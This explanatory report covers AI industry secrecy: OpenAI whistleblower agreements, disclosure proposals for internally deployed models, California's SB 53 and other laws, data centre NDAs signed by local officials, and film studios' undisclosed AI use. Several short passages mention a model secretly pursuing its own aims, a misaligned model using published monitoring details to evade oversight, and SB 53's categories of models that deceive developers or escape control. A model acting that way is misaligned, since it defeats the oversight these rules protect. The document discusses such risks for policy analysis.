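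The letter came with few specific allegations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying news coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it at the time. The signatories may have had little to reveal, or their agreements may have kept them from revealing it, and an outsider couldn't tell which. Two months later Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how it protected whistleblowers. They cited several episodes, including the testing of an unreleased version of GPT-4 in 2022, according to The Verge's *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI's safety record* (2024).

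Even employees whose contracts let them speak out can fear losing their jobs if they do. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger protections, argue that staff will see the case as a warning whatever the real reason for the firing, because retaliation is so hard to prove.

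### The complaint to the SEC

On July 1, 2024, one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets. They had already filed a formal complaint about OpenAI's agreements. Their law firm listed four alleged violations in Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024):

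- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements were themselves confidential.
- Staff had to give up the rewards that Congress created for people whose tips lead to penalties.

The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement and make it tell past and present staff about their rights. OpenAI replied its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with government bodies, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint.

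Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned against such agreements, tried to find out their effect. He asked OpenAI how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and how often the company had agreed (Grassley, 2024). Even a full answer would not have counted employees who never requested permission.

The complaint relied mainly on Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011. The rule forbids impeding anyone from communicating with the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore break the rule by having staff sign an agreement that restricts such communication, even if it never sues anyone.

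The rule protects only reports to the SEC, though, not warnings to journalists or other regulators, and it mostly covers possible securities violations. If an AI company tells investors that it tests every model for a month and then tests one for a week, an employee can report this to the SEC as possible fraud. But the same hurried test may break no securities law if the company promised investors nothing. NHTSA regulates car safety, so it could tell Tesla that its testers' agreements were unacceptable, but no US agency has a comparable role for AI models.

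### Models that stay inside the company

For some uses of AI, employees are the only people who can notice a problem. One such use is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The most capable models start out this way, and some may never be released. A company whose model speeds up its own research has a reason to keep it from competitors, and each gain may help it build the next model sooner.

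Customers complain about a public product, researchers test it and journalists try to break it. A model used only inside a company doesn't get this outside scrutiny. It may also have access that no customer would get, such as to the code that trains the next model. Stix and colleagues worry most about a model that secretly pursues aims of its own while doing this work, and about a company gaining enormous power before anyone outside realises. Both scenarios are speculative, but ordinary mistakes are just as hard to see from outside.

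Sometimes a company's internal failure affects an outsider, who can then report it, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. If OpenAI's agents had damaged only OpenAI's own systems, the public would have depended on the company or its staff to disclose it.

### What developers could disclose

Stix and colleagues proposed in 2025 that companies write a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and safeguards, before using a highly capable model internally. Selected staff and government agencies would see it, but not the public. The company would also set rules on who may use the model and have a dedicated board oversee the decision.

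*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed list. Its definition is also broader, covering any model a developer uses for sensitive internal work such as AI research, even if customers can buy the same model. Under the narrower definition, a company could exclude a model by releasing it, even though its most dangerous use might still be internal.

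| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; share of the company's internal AI computing that goes to these models |
| Usage | Kinds of task; how long models work without human direction; share of changes to the training process that an expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring in place; whether anyone has tested if the model can fool it |
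| Governance | Prohibited uses; roughly how many staff have access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

Disclosing some of this information could make the problem worse. If a company announces that it has moved much of its computing power to AI-run research, competitors may feel they have to do the same. Details of the monitoring could help an attacker, or even a misaligned model that reads them, evade it. Companies also worry about exposing their research strategy, and frequent testing costs money.

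Charnock and colleagues answer that the public could get summaries, sometimes after a delay, while regulators or trusted outsiders get the details, under a nondisclosure agreement if necessary. They would accept new test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Companies already publish some such information. For example, Anthropic disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos Preview, a model it had restricted.

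This is a reasonable answer to the worry about attackers, and there is some evidence that confidential access improves safety. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. The answer is weaker on competition, because the figures most likely to alarm a rival are also the ones the public most needs to judge how fast AI research is accelerating. Charnock and colleagues concede that they can't fully remove the risk to a company's reputation either. They think companies benefit from finding bad practices early, but a company that expects trouble from a regulator may disagree.

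### California's SB 53

California turned part of this into law with SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) had recommended whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. The law's definitions determine most of what anyone has to report.

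A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

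A "critical safety incident" is one of the following:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

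Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These duties also cover internal models, and the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

The public learns much less. A developer must publish a transparency report when it "deploys" a model, which the law defines as making it available to a third party, so a model that stays inside the company needs no such report. Large developers instead send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and the law exempts them and the incident reports from California's public-records act.

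Any employee is protected when reporting a suspected violation of the law, including SB 53, to a government agency. Only "covered employees", whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a danger that involves no violation. The danger must be "specific and substantial" and result from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it, but not to the press. SB 53 also bans contracts that stop them from making these reports.

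The right to report violations may prove the more useful one. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids materially false statements about it. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee who sees the company break its own framework can therefore report a violation of state law. A company may respond, however, by promising less in its framework.

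LawAI, a legal research institute, also finds several gaps. It is unclear exactly who counts as a covered employee, and it is hard to judge in advance whether a new kind of failure could hurt more than 50 people, the law's threshold. The Labor Commissioner can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, although an employee can also sue for damages. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and report its contents to their boards every quarter, but the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change anything.

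SB 53 does not protect contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models. An earlier version of the bill included them. An analysis for the California Legislature lists their removal among the late amendments, which also made internal risk assessments confidential, limited some incident categories to incidents that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. When the San Francisco Public Press asked why, the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said he could not recall the details. Letters in the legislature's files show that opponents had objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions.

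These omissions matter more because the state does not inspect anyone. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also focuses on catastrophic harm from the largest models. It requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

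Workers in New York get their main protection from the state's general whistleblower law. It covers contractors as well as employees, and it protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that significant harm to a single person can be enough. A tester in New York may therefore have better protection under this general law than a tester in San Francisco has under SB 53, which was written for AI.

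Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Developers who sign the code agree to describe how they themselves use a model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues object that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what the description should contain.

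The European threshold for reporting incidents is far lower than California's. Under the AI Act, makers of the most capable models must report serious incidents, which include serious harm to one person's health. The EU's code of practice allows up to 15 days to report such harm and 10 to report a death. But the Act mainly governs models that a company places on the EU market, so it may not cover a model used only inside the company that developed it. A separate EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, including self-employed contractors.

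### The proposed federal law

Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with five other senators from both parties. It would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of victims. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes about retaliation into private arbitration.

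Sources differ on whether the original bill covers independent contractors. Luskin, in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, says that it does, while Sayidali and colleagues say that a later version added them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that the legislation could still leave out evaluators whom a company hires to test its models, and employees who report violations of state AI law.

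The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* lists no later step. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered a nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress had not finished that bill by early December.

Congress might also weaken the state laws. A House draft from June 2026 would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft would do the same and let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan reported in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

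### A contractor finds a fault

In an invented case, a large AI developer hires a self-employed tester for three months. She discovers that an AI agent the company uses internally to write code introduced a fault into its public chatbot. For nine days, the chatbot gave some users the wrong dosage information for common medicines. Two people went to hospital and recovered. The company fixed the fault and told nobody outside, and the tester's contract forbids her to mention it. The table applies each law as if these events had happened where that law is in force.

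| Law | Status in December 2026 | Is she protected? | Must the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Probably not, because she is a contractor | Probably not |
| New York's RAISE Act and general whistleblower law | RAISE Act due in January 2027; whistleblower law in force | Probably, under the whistleblower law | Probably not, even once the RAISE Act applies |
| EU AI Act, code of practice and whistleblower directive | In force, though the code is voluntary | Probably, if she reports a suspected breach of EU law | Probably, if the company offers the agent's model in the EU |
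| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed | Probably, if it passes and covers her type of contract | No, the bill only protects people who report |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force | Only if she tells the SEC about a possible securities violation | No |

The California answers are the least certain. Two injuries are far below the catastrophic threshold, but there is no minimum number of victims for an incident in which "loss of control" of a model injures someone. The company would say that the agent made a coding error and that nobody lost control of it. A court might disagree, since nobody stopped the faulty code before it reached the public.

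She could also argue that she was really an employee. LawAI thinks this might work for contractors who spend years working full-time for one company, but it would be hard to argue after only three months. Even a permanent employee in her position would need to point to a broken law, because the danger itself was too small for SB 53 to cover. If the company's safety framework dealt only with catastrophic risks, she might not find a violation there.

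## Data centre agreements signed by local officials

A company that wants to build a data centre often asks mayors, state senators and county boards to keep information secret, as AI companies' staff and testers promise to do, even though these officials work for the public rather than the company.

Data centres house servers, including those that train and run AI models. The agreements local officials sign about them conceal AI infrastructure rather than the use of AI on people. Residents who aren't told about a project lose the chance to object before officials approve the site, and to ask how much electricity and water it will use and what tax breaks it will receive. In a facial recognition case, by contrast, a defendant may lose the chance to contest a decision that software made about them.

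### What officials agree not to say

Louisiana's development agency, Louisiana Economic Development (LED), has a standard NDA for officials it brings into talks with companies. Type Investigations (2026), which examined these agreements with the Gulf States Newsroom, a group of public radio stations, found that they bar officials from disclosing any information about a project, including the company's name. Officials use code names such as "Project Gondor" instead. Some companies add agreements of their own for the more sensitive details. Meta made everyone in the talks over Hyperion, its huge data centre in Richland Parish, sign one. (A parish is Louisiana's equivalent of a county.)

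David Cuillier, who runs a freedom of information project at the University of Florida, objects to a Louisiana NDA that requires the state to seek protective orders against public-records requests. He thinks the NDA also lets the company veto public statements and is meant to keep its own existence secret, according to 10/12 Industry Report's *NDAs have become central to the pursuit of Louisiana megaprojects*.

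Even when residents know who is building a data centre, they may not know who will use it. Developers often rent space to other companies, and *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026) lists the names of possible tenants among the things developers want to keep private.

The terms of a data centre's electricity supply can stay secret after the project is approved. The utility Entergy agreed to build three gas-fired plants to supply Meta's Hyperion site, with a combined output equal to a fifth of Entergy's current supply in Louisiana. The state's Public Service Commission approved the plan in August 2025, after Entergy strengthened protections against a jump in household bills. AP's *Louisiana's $3B power upgrade for Meta project raises questions*, also published in Newsday, explains that NDAs still hide how much Meta will pay. Household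 customers therefore can't check for themselves whether Meta is covering the cost of the plants. The commissioners could read the contract but not reveal its details, and consumer advocates failed to make Meta give sworn testimony. Davante Lewis, the only one of the five commissioners to vote no, said he still did not know how much electricity the site would use.

Water use can be just as hard to find out. In Wisconsin, Racine County released records of a Microsoft data centre's expected water use only after a lawsuit, according to Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth*.

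Some officials keep data centre agreements secret from their own colleagues. The mayor of Columbiana, Alabama, signed an NDA with the developer DigiPowerX without consulting the city council. SEJ's *An Alabama Mayor Signed an NDA With a Data Center Developer* recounts that *Inside Climate News* obtained the text through a records request.

### Rapides Parish, from first NDA to town hall

Applied Digital, a Dallas developer, is building a $3.6 billion campus on former cotton and soybean fields near Boyce, a town of about 1,000 people in Rapides Parish, central Louisiana. The first phase will draw 300 megawatts, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day. The state is giving a sales tax break on the equipment. NPR used records requests to reconstruct most of the dates below, in an investigation published by Michigan Public as *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center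 talks in NDAs* (2026). The March entry comes from the Rapides Parish Journal's *Louisiana’s data center boom reaches new heights* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What residents could know |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Members of LED sign NDAs with Applied Digital | Nothing |
| Late 2025 | Rumours spread, and residents who ask get silence or hear that the details are confidential | That something may be coming |
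| January 2026 | The local board negotiating the deal signs NDAs | The same rumours |
| March 30, 2026 | The local paper names Applied Digital and reports site work near Boyce | The developer and the location |
| April 23, 2026 | The board approves the deal in a public meeting, with little discussion | That the board has approved it |
| May 2026 | The state issues a press release | The official announcement |
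| June 2026 | Residents question the board and the company at a town hall | Some answers, but not the environmental study |

State officials knew about the project at least 15 months before the newspaper reported it, and the paper's readers then had 24 days before the vote. Many people found out even later. Foster Hensel, a beekeeper who lives a few miles from the site, told NPR in August that he had heard about it only weeks before. Site work started before the board voted, which suggests that the company did not expect to lose the vote.

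The code names were "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". At least five state senators, the parish assessor and every board member of the England Economic and Industrial Development District, a state-created body, signed non-disclosure agreements. The district's director, Ralph Hennessy, said Applied Digital had required the agreements. But the company's chief executive, Wes Cummins, said it generally let local officials decide how to inform the public.

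At the town hall, officials and company representatives said an outside study had found that the environmental impact would be negligible, but said they would not release the study. Residents blamed the NDAs. Whatever the legal reason, months after the vote the people living next to the site still had to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence.

### How common the agreements are

The best count comes from Louisiana. Using records requested from Louisiana Economic Development (LED), the Gulf States Newsroom and Type Investigations reported in March 2026 that at least 50 public officials had signed NDAs since Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024. By August the count had reached 54. No elected official had signed one with the agency in the last four years of Landry's predecessor's term.

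According to *In Louisiana, NDAs covered up a data center deal* (Hawkins, 2026), many of the 54 agreements concerned data centres, but some named other projects or none, so 54 is not the number of data centre deals. One state representative signed because of a steel mill, and the lieutenant governor signed because of a golf tournament. The March count also relied on LED's files, so it could easily have missed agreements that companies signed directly with a parish or town.

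Eric Bonds and Viktor Newby found NDAs in at least 25 of the 31 cases they surveyed in Virginia in 2025. Michigan Public describes the 31 cases as data centre projects, but AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development* describes them as localities with an existing, approved or proposed data centre. If AI Now is right, the survey shows that most of these local governments had signed at least one NDA. It does not show that 80 percent of projects had NDAs, because a county with ten data centres and one NDA would count only once.

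Saxena mentions five Wisconsin communities that signed NDAs tied to possible data centres. Without a total for comparison, this shows only that the practice exists there. Bonds heard from reporters and activists in several other states after he published, but people who had encountered such secrecy were the most likely to contact him. Hawkins says it is hard to know how often companies use these NDAs nationally.

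Minnesota House of Representatives coverage of a hearing describes two cases that look much like Boyce. A Pine Island resident told state legislators that people there had four months' notice of a data centre, while the city and the developer had more than two years. In Hermantown, an NDA stopped the city from discussing a proposed Google data centre until someone used the state's public-records law to get the information released.

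### Do the reasons justify the secrecy?

Companies often approach a town while they are still comparing sites. Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents, says an NDA keeps nearby towns from learning which properties a developer is considering. Susan Bourgeois, who heads Louisiana Economic Development, says a company looking at several states doesn't want Louisiana to know what Mississippi is offering, or vice versa. The company may also want to hide its interest in a region from competitors.

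Companies ordinarily hide their plans from competitors, but hiding one government's offer from another mostly helps the company. Suppose, with invented figures, that a data centre is worth $100 million to one parish and $60 million to its only rival. If both could see the offers, the first parish would win with a tax break just above $60 million. But when offers are secret, the company can falsely hint that the rival has offered $85 million, and the officials' NDAs forbid them from checking with each other.

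Pat Garofalo of the American Economic Liberties Project, a group that campaigns against corporate power, traces the use of these non-disclosure agreements to Amazon's search for a second headquarters in 2018. Amazon made every competing city and state sign one. He thinks the offers reached billions of dollars because no bidder knew what the others were offering. Louisiana has its own reason to hide a bid, since Mississippi could otherwise offer slightly more, but that reason no longer applies once the company has picked a site.

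The risk of driving up land prices can also justify secrecy early on. A farmer who learns that one of the world's richest companies needs his field will ask for more money. The company can protect itself by buying options, which give it the right to purchase land later at a fixed price, and by making the purchase depend on official approval. Once it holds the options, publicity can't raise the price of those plots. It is also not obvious that officials should help a company buy land cheaply from the people they represent.

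Secrecy over land also gives people who know about a project an advantage over their neighbours. Floodlight's *Louisiana senator helped secure Meta's largest data center* reports that State Senator Jay Morris, who helped bring Hyperion to Richland Parish, sold land beside it. Such a sale may be proper, but nobody would need to ask whether it was if everyone had known about the project from the start.

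Cummins says his company, Applied Digital, uses NDAs mainly to prevent insider trading. Its shares trade publicly, and news of a new campus could move the price. He says an NDA protects officials who don't know the rules from breaking them by accident. But a written warning could tell officials not to trade on the news or pass it to someone who would, without stopping them from answering residents after the company has announced the project. The company can remove the danger altogether by announcing the project before the vote, since nobody can gain an unfair advantage from news that everyone has. Delaying the announcement leaves more people holding market-sensitive information for longer.

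An NDA doesn't guarantee that officials report their stock trades on time either. WWNO's *The first rule of NDAs* (2026) reports that US Representative Julia Letlow, who signed an NDA with Meta that matched Landry's, disclosed stock trades late. The late disclosure is not evidence that she traded on anything she learned.

Developers also want to protect financing terms and engineering plans, and the argument for keeping these secret can still hold after officials vote. Residents rarely need to know the interest rate on a developer's loan, and a cooling design may contain a trade secret. The argument is weaker for the cooling system's total water use, which reveals little about the design and a lot about the effect on the town.

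| What a company wants to hide | How long the reason for hiding it lasts |
|---|---|
| Other sites it is considering, and what they offer | Until it picks a site |
| Which land it wants | Until it has the right to buy |
| News that could move its share price | Until it announces the project, which it can do before the vote |
| A possible tenant's name | Until the tenant commits, though residents have a claim to know by the vote |
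| Loan terms and trade secrets in the design | Possibly for good |
| Total power and water demand, and tax breaks | None of these reasons justifies silence once officials are ready to vote |

West Feliciana Parish, also in Louisiana, applied a similar distinction. Its president, Kenny Havard, refused to use NDAs for a $10 billion data centre, nearly three times the announced cost of the one near Boyce. He told NPR that NDAs make sense only when a company shares proprietary information, and that land sales and tax incentives should be public. The parish posted the signed deal on its website, along with appraisals and agreements on power and water. Residents still worry about noise, bills and the tax breaks, but they can read the terms. The deal counts against Bourgeois's claim that without NDAs her agency's work "just doesn't happen", though one success doesn't prove that no company would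 walk away.

Bourgeois also argues that NDAs make government more open because they let her agency bring more officials into the talks earlier. That may be true inside government, but every official who signs is one fewer person whom residents can ask. When Abigail Whittington of Shreveport heard in November 2025 that a data centre might be coming, she asked her mayor and her state legislators, who had all signed NDAs, and none gave her an answer. Three months later, Landry announced that Amazon would spend $12 billion there. Danny McCormick, a state representative from the area, says he was not asked to sign, and he learned of the project from the announcement.

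Bourgeois suggests that communities that don't want data centres pass zoning rules before a project appears. Bruce Hamilton, a law professor at Tulane University, answers that nobody can legislate in advance against every kind of development. His objection is weaker for data centres now that they are widely known, and Saxena reports that at least 14 Ohio municipalities have passed bans or restrictions. But zoning can only settle whether a town allows data centres at all, so a town that would accept one on good terms still needs to see the proposed terms.

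The public in Louisiana can still take part at later stages. Major facilities need environmental permits with a comment period, and the elected Public Service Commission must approve power agreements for the largest users. In December 2025, however, the commission voted 4 to 1 to speed up its approval of power plants for industrial projects, which leaves residents less time to catch up.

### What Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised

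In March 2026 Microsoft said it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with local governments. Amazon made a similar announcement in October, days after Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee questioned the practice. OpenAI followed in the week of the November midterm elections, but kept what Saxena calls narrow protections for confidential business information.

The pledges weaken the argument that the industry can't build without these agreements, since three of its largest customers and builders now say they can. A mayor can also cite the pledges when one of these companies asks her to sign. OpenAI's exception is reasonable if it covers information like engineering plans, but its wording matters because a company could also call its electricity demand confidential business information.

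The pledges have a larger gap because a data centre usually involves several companies. Saxena points out that they cover agreements between the pledging companies and public officials, but not always those that partners or contractors sign. Two confidentiality agreements between OpenAI's partners and Wisconsin's economic development agency still cover an OpenAI project in the state. OpenAI can therefore keep its pledge while officials there remain barred from discussing its data centre.

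The same thing could happen in a place like Boyce if Amazon or Microsoft rented space from an independent developer, because the company's pledge would not bind the developer that had negotiated with the parish. The companies could fix this by refusing to rent from or build with partners who ask officials for NDAs, and by telling existing partners to release the officials who have signed. OpenAI had to give its former employees a similar release in 2024.

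Nobody can yet judge whether the promises have changed much. OpenAI made its promise a month ago, and a company that breaks one faces embarrassment but probably no legal penalty. Meta, which required its own NDA for Hyperion, is not among the companies Saxena lists.

### Delaware's law and the bills that failed

Lawmakers in more than a dozen states introduced bills in 2026 to stop governments from signing these agreements. Miller (2026) found in *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* that only Delaware's had passed a legislature by August 21.

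| State | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delaware | Ban on NDAs that keep information about large data centres from the public | Law |
| Florida | Similar ban, within a wider data centre bill | The bill became law without the ban |
| North Dakota | Ban covering data centres and industrial projects, with penalties for companies | Senate rejected it |
| Minnesota | Limits on NDAs for local officials, staff and consultants | Reached the House floor but had not passed by late August |
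| Utah | Ban, plus publication of any forbidden NDA | Had not passed by late August |

A Delaware law forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities to sign NDAs that would restrict public access to information about potential or actual large data centres. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) defines "large" as using, or being able to use, at least 100 megawatts. As introduced, the bill also made such agreements void and unenforceable, according to the local broadcaster WBOC. The state Senate passed the bill by 20 votes to 0 and the House by 37 to 3, according to LegiScan's *DE SB312* (2026). The governor had signed it by mid-September, according to the tracker *Legislative Advocacy* (2026).

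The first phase of the campus near Boyce would be three times the Delaware threshold. A 90-megawatt site would fall below it, although by the same conversion that is enough power for about 60,000 homes. The words "capable of using" should make it harder for a developer to avoid the law by starting small in a building designed to use more power. The law does not cover factories, warehouses, or agreements between private parties, such as a developer and a landowner. It restricts contracts, so a company can probably still claim that a trade secret is exempt from a records request.

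Florida nearly adopted a broader rule. The Senate's version (Florida Senate, 2026) had no such threshold in its definition of a data centre and also covered private bodies acting on a public agency's behalf. That would have stopped a county from handing the negotiations, and the NDA, to a private development group. Mahoney's *Florida lawmakers weaken data center regulations* reports that technology companies lobbied against the ban for weeks, saying they needed confidentiality in the early stages. The House removed the ban on March 11, and the Senate accepted the change. The final law deals with electricity costs and orders a study of data centres by July 2027, according to Route Fifty's *Florida has a new law regulating AI data centers* (2026). The senators who lost said they would urge local officials not to sign NDAs, the Miami Herald (2026) reported.

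The companies' objection was a better argument for limiting how long an NDA can last than for removing the whole ban. A legislature could allow an NDA until a company picks a site or applies for approval. Then, a fixed number of weeks before voting, officials would have to publish the company's name, the expected power and water use, and any tax breaks.

North Dakota's Senate rejected a bill on data center nondisclosure agreements by 32 to 15 on September 3, according to News From The States' *Data center nondisclosure bill dies in North Dakota Senate vote* (2026). Governor Kelly Armstrong had told senators that existing transparency laws were enough, though he acknowledged that people could debate how well the state enforced them. He and others also thought it made no sense to punish a company because an official had signed something illegal. Terry Effertz, who leads the industry group TechND,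 warned that the bill could halt a project "over a paperwork violation". News From The States' *North Dakota governor says data center transparency bill not needed* (2026) describes the hearing, which a vice president of Applied Digital attended.

Effertz's objection is fair against penalties that could stop construction, but it doesn't apply to a law that cancels only the NDA, as the bills in Delaware and Utah proposed. Armstrong's objection is harder to accept, because the bill's sponsor, Senator Tim Mathern, said breaking the state's open-records law had very little consequence.

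Public access to these agreements depends on enforcement of records laws, as Louisiana shows. Governor Landry signed a law that lets officials ignore records requests without consequences, according to a July investigation by Type Investigations (2026). Courts can still order disclosure. In May, a Louisiana judge ordered Ascension Parish to release its NDAs with industrial developers, but the parish appealed, Louisiana Voice (2026) reported. An appeal can easily last longer than the weeks between a public notice and a vote.

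Governors can act without a legislature, but only over their own agencies. In August Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, banned the agencies he oversees from using NDAs on data centre projects. His order doesn't cover counties and townships, which often decide how land is used. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, wants Congress to bar developers from making such agreements with state and local governments. A federal ban would apply in every state and bind developers that have made no pledge.

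Delaware's law allows officials to speak but doesn't require them to. If Louisiana had had the same law in late 2025, members of the Rapides Parish board could have answered residents who asked about the rumours, or said nothing until the vote.

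## Film studios that use AI and do not say so

Public pressure pushed Microsoft and Amazon to promise more openness about data centres, but it seems to make film studios less open about AI. A studio is usually free to say that it used generative AI, meaning a system that produces text, images, video or sound. By several accounts, many studios keep quiet because they fear how audiences and unions will react.

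### What studios tell investors and job applicants

*Everyone Is Already Using AI (And Hiding It)*, a June 2025 article in *New York* magazine, put the number of AI studios operating in Hollywood at nearly 100 (Shapiro, 2025). That many companies suggests demand, or at least investors who expect it, but the number doesn't show whose films contain their work.

A year later the *Los Angeles Times* built a program with an AI coding tool to collect the big studios' public job adverts. In late June 2026, nearly 30 of about 250 vacancies were related to AI, according to Bahamonde (2026) in *La inteligencia artificial irrumpe en Hollywood mientras la industria la rechaza*.

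Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* quotes the investigation, which reported that Disney, Netflix and Amazon advertised for people to work on AI for visual effects, animation, sound and dubbing. Skywalker Sound, an audio post-production unit, seemed to be building its own models, including some that apply one speaker's tone and pitch to new material. The job adverts from Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros. and Sony appeared to be for AI work in marketing, distribution and audience analysis. No studio advertised for people to build AI that writes scripts or creates actors.

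The job adverts are fairly good evidence, since studios have little reason to advertise jobs that don't exist. But not all of them concern making films with AI. Three of Disney's were for "content security", which includes guarding against piracy. Viewers also can't use an advert to find out what is in a particular film, because it shows only what the studio plans to do.

Netflix has reported the largest number of titles made with AI. It told shareholders in a July 2026 letter that it had used generative AI in roughly 300 titles that year, most heavily in post-production. Engadget's *Netflix says it's already used AI in 'roughly 300' titles this year* lists the three that the company named. A subscriber cannot tell from the letter which other titles were made with AI, and a labour economist cannot use it to check whether those productions hired fewer effects artists.

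Netflix is open about using AI and about the savings. Its co-chief, Ted Sarandos, has said that AI-enhanced footage in *The American Experiment*, one of the three named titles, took half the time and half the money of other options, according to The Economist's *Hollywood is entering its AI era*. Amazon's head of AI studios, Albert Cheng, told Axios that the company uses AI to map scenes before filming and to support effects afterwards (*Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement*). The Citizen's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP, describes studios as using the technology "more and more openly". It is still hard to find out which films contain it, and where.

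### Who says that studios are hiding it

The evidence of deliberate concealment is weaker. Janice Min, who runs the trade publisher Ankler Media, said in a 2026 interview that studios used AI more than they admitted and were "lying about how much they're using it". She was fairly certain that every film nominated for best picture that year had used AI in production. Landymore, in *Hollywood Is Lying to Everyone About How Much AI They’re Using*, advises some scepticism, partly because "AI" can mean effects software much older than ChatGPT. If Min counts such software and a studio doesn't, they could disagree about how much AI the studio uses without either of them lying.

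Yoland Yan, a co-founder of ComfyUI, told the *Los Angeles Times* that plenty of studios were hiring for AI but "never talk about it in public". Semafor attributed the remark to "an industry executive", which makes it sound like an admission from a studio. ComfyUI helps studios manage different AI tools. Yan probably knows what studios are doing, but his business also benefits if hesitant studios believe their rivals have already started using AI.

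Peter Woodbridge, who wrote a book on AI and entertainment, told *The Economist* that many studios follow a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. Unnamed sources in the *Los Angeles Times* called AI Hollywood's new cosmetic surgery because everyone knows about it and few admit it. The claim that concealment is widespread therefore rests largely on anonymous sources and named people who don't speak for a studio.

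Some of the AI use that studios kept quiet about in 2025 may also have been minor. *The Limits of Disruption*, an academic article based on interviews with visual effects practitioners and on news coverage from the first half of that year, found that practitioners valued generative AI mainly for early ideas and quick prototypes. They used it little in finished shots, partly because it could not reliably keep details consistent between shots. Netflix's figure suggests that AI use in finished work has grown since, although a title could count towards the 300 because of one small repair.

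Film productions commonly make people sign NDAs to protect plots and unreleased footage, and a broad NDA could easily cover the software they use too. But none of this reporting documents a production NDA that covers AI use. It attributes the silence about AI to fear of a backlash, so banning such clauses might change very little.

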